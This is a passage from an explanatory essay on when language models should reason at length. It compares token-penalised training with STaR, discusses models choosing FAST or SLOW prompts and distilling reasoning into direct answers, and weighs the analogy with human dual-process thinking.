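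It did shorten the reasoning, though. The training set had 4,096 questions on science, common sense, school mathematics and logic. The table compares the results with those from prompting and from STaR, an older method that keeps any chain that reaches the right answer, whatever its length. The accuracy figures are rescaled averages across the test sets.

| Method | Llama 3B: accuracy | Tokens | Llama 8B: accuracy | Tokens |
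|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 33.5% | 0 | 45.8% | 0 |
| Prompt with worked examples | 34.8% | 262 | 56.4% | 254 |
| STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 61.9% | 215 |
| Training with a price | 50.1% | 171 | 63.5% | 146 |

The models penalized for longer thinking wrote 23% and 32% fewer tokens than STaR, and 35% and 42% fewer than the models given only worked examples. They were slightly more accurate than STaR, but the difference is within the margin of error.

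A model could also save tokens by writing less on every question, so De Sabbata and colleagues tested whether the models cut more on easy questions, meaning those the model could answer correctly without reasoning. The models penalized for longer reasoning cut their reasoning more on easy questions than STaR did, by up to 50% relative to hard ones. This is encouraging but not conclusive. Immediate answers were least accurate on mathematics and logic, so a model that had only learned to write less about science and common sense would show a similar gap without adjusting to the difficulty of each question.

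Later work trains the decision itself. Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026), in *Think²*, describe AdaCoT, a 2025 method by Lou and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to start reasoning, balancing accuracy against the amount of computation. They object that the resulting trigger is a black box, which is true, but so is the rest of the network.

### Judging a question before answering it

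Elenjical and colleagues asked the model to classify each question as FAST or SLOW before answering, instead of training a trigger. The classification took at most 60 tokens. The same model then answered using either a plain prompt or a slow one. The main slow prompt told the model to plan, monitor its work and evaluate the result, and they also tried ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They used Llama-3 and Qwen-3, each with about 8 billion weights.

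Some of the results:

| Model and test | Slow prompt | Always fast | Always slow | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, correcting errors | Plan and monitor | 52.9% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama, correcting errors | Step by step | 52.9% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Llama, school mathematics | Plan and monitor | 80.7% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen, writing programs | Step by step | 74.9% | 85.3% | 74.5% |
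| Qwen, predicting a program's output | Plan and monitor | 55.5% | 55.9% | 57.9% |

When Llama chose for itself whether to think fast or slow, it kept only about a quarter of the slow prompts' benefit in correcting errors. Elenjical and colleagues think the model judged questions by surface features, so it treated short questions as easy even when they needed careful logic. The choice was also final, so the model could not switch to slow thinking after wrongly choosing fast.

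The small Llama model, which used slow thinking too little on another test, used it too much on school mathematics. Its score when it chose how to think was identical to its score when it always used the slow prompt. This suggests that it chose the slow prompt for practically every question, even though that prompt lowered its score by 11 points.

I wouldn't put much weight on the last row, where choosing did better than either prompt alone. On the same test, Llama got 5.25% right with the fast prompt and 5.12% with the slow one, yet 11.25% when it chose between them. If choosing were the only difference, even a perfect chooser could score at most 10.37%, the sum of the two. The models picked their tokens without randomness, so something else must have changed between the runs. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, though the losses of 10 points or more are harder to explain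 away.

The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate thinking from not thinking, because Qwen's built-in reasoning stayed on throughout and the plain prompt for mathematics asked for the bare number only in the last line, which left room for working above it. The models failed mainly at picking the better prompt.

There is other evidence of wasted thinking. The SOMA experiments suggest that at least a third of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on ordinary problems was unnecessary. De Sabbata and colleagues also tested the standard chat versions of their Llama models, which wrote around 260 tokens per question, almost regardless of its difficulty.

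All of these models are far smaller than the ones the leading laboratories sell, which may judge much better. But some hard questions would still look easy to a bigger model. Elenjical and colleagues suggest letting the model draft part of an answer first, or switching to slow reasoning when its confidence drops. Either would bring it closer to the default-interventionist model, in which the doubt is about an answer as well as the question.

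### Training slow results into fast answers

Practice makes some of people's slow thinking fast, and training can do something similar for a network. De Sabbata and colleagues adapted expert iteration, a method that Anthony and colleagues introduced in 2017 with the board game Hex. A program slowly searches many moves ahead for a good one, and a network learns to predict the move found by the search. The network can then suggest good moves immediately, which improves the search and gives the network better moves to learn from.

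In Hex, the network learns the move but not the search that led to it. STaR and its successors train the model on the reasoning as well as the answer, so the model gets better at slow thinking but doesn't learn to do without it. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models in the SOMA experiments, also learned from written reasoning, in this case produced by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It needs less compute to run than DeepSeek-R1, but it still writes out its reasoning. Penalizing the model for each token it uses goes part of the way towards a fast answer, since the model learns from its shorter chains of reasoning.

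Developers can also remove the reasoning entirely and train the model on only the question and the final answer. This should work best when there is a short route to the answer, as with a familiar type of question that the model used to answer at needless length. Long multiplication may have no such route. The network would have to fit all the steps into one or two passes, or memorise the answers to problems it has seen, which wouldn't help with new ones. In De Sabbata's tests, models did poorly on mathematics and logic when they answered immediately, which suggests that these tasks depend heavily on the written steps, although those models had no special training in answering immediately.

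Besides helping the model reach the answer, the working lets the model or a reader find the line where a sum went wrong, which neither could do if the model wrote only "418".

Training can also pass on bad reasoning. Suppose a model writes 100 chains of reasoning about questions with two possible answers. In 60 the reasoning is sound and the answer is right, and in the other 40 the reasoning is flawed and the answer is right half the time. If developers keep every chain with a right answer, they will keep about 80, of which about 20 will have flawed reasoning. A model trained on these chains learns to reason badly some of the time. One advantage of deleting the reasoning before training is that it avoids this problem, at least where someone can check the answers.

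### How far the comparison with people goes

The circularity argument requires that whatever starts slow thinking not depend on its result. Language models meet this requirement easily. GPT-5's router, the FAST or SLOW label and the first token of a reply all come before the reasoning, so none of them depends on its result.

These models don't need two competing intuitions either. A model can start reasoning about 17 × 24 because it looks like the kind of question where reasoning helped in training, even if the model has no candidate answer yet, whether 408 or anything else. This is close to what Kołeczek and Sekerdej propose for people. The models show that a switch of this kind can be built, which the verbal theories could not show. They are not evidence that people have one, and Llama's choices show that such a switch can work badly.

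Models also learn very differently from people, because every answer a model gives in training can be checked against the right one. This reveals the model's confident mistakes, while people often can't find out about theirs.

The analogy is weakest for the slow system. The written reasoning serves quite well as working memory, but no second mechanism takes over when it begins. The same weights produce every token, including the ones that start and end the reasoning, so the model could go on or stop at each step. "Fast" and "slow" are convenient names for the two ends of a range, because the amount of thinking can take any value between nothing and the limit, and even the menus that Anthropic and OpenAI offer have more than two settings.
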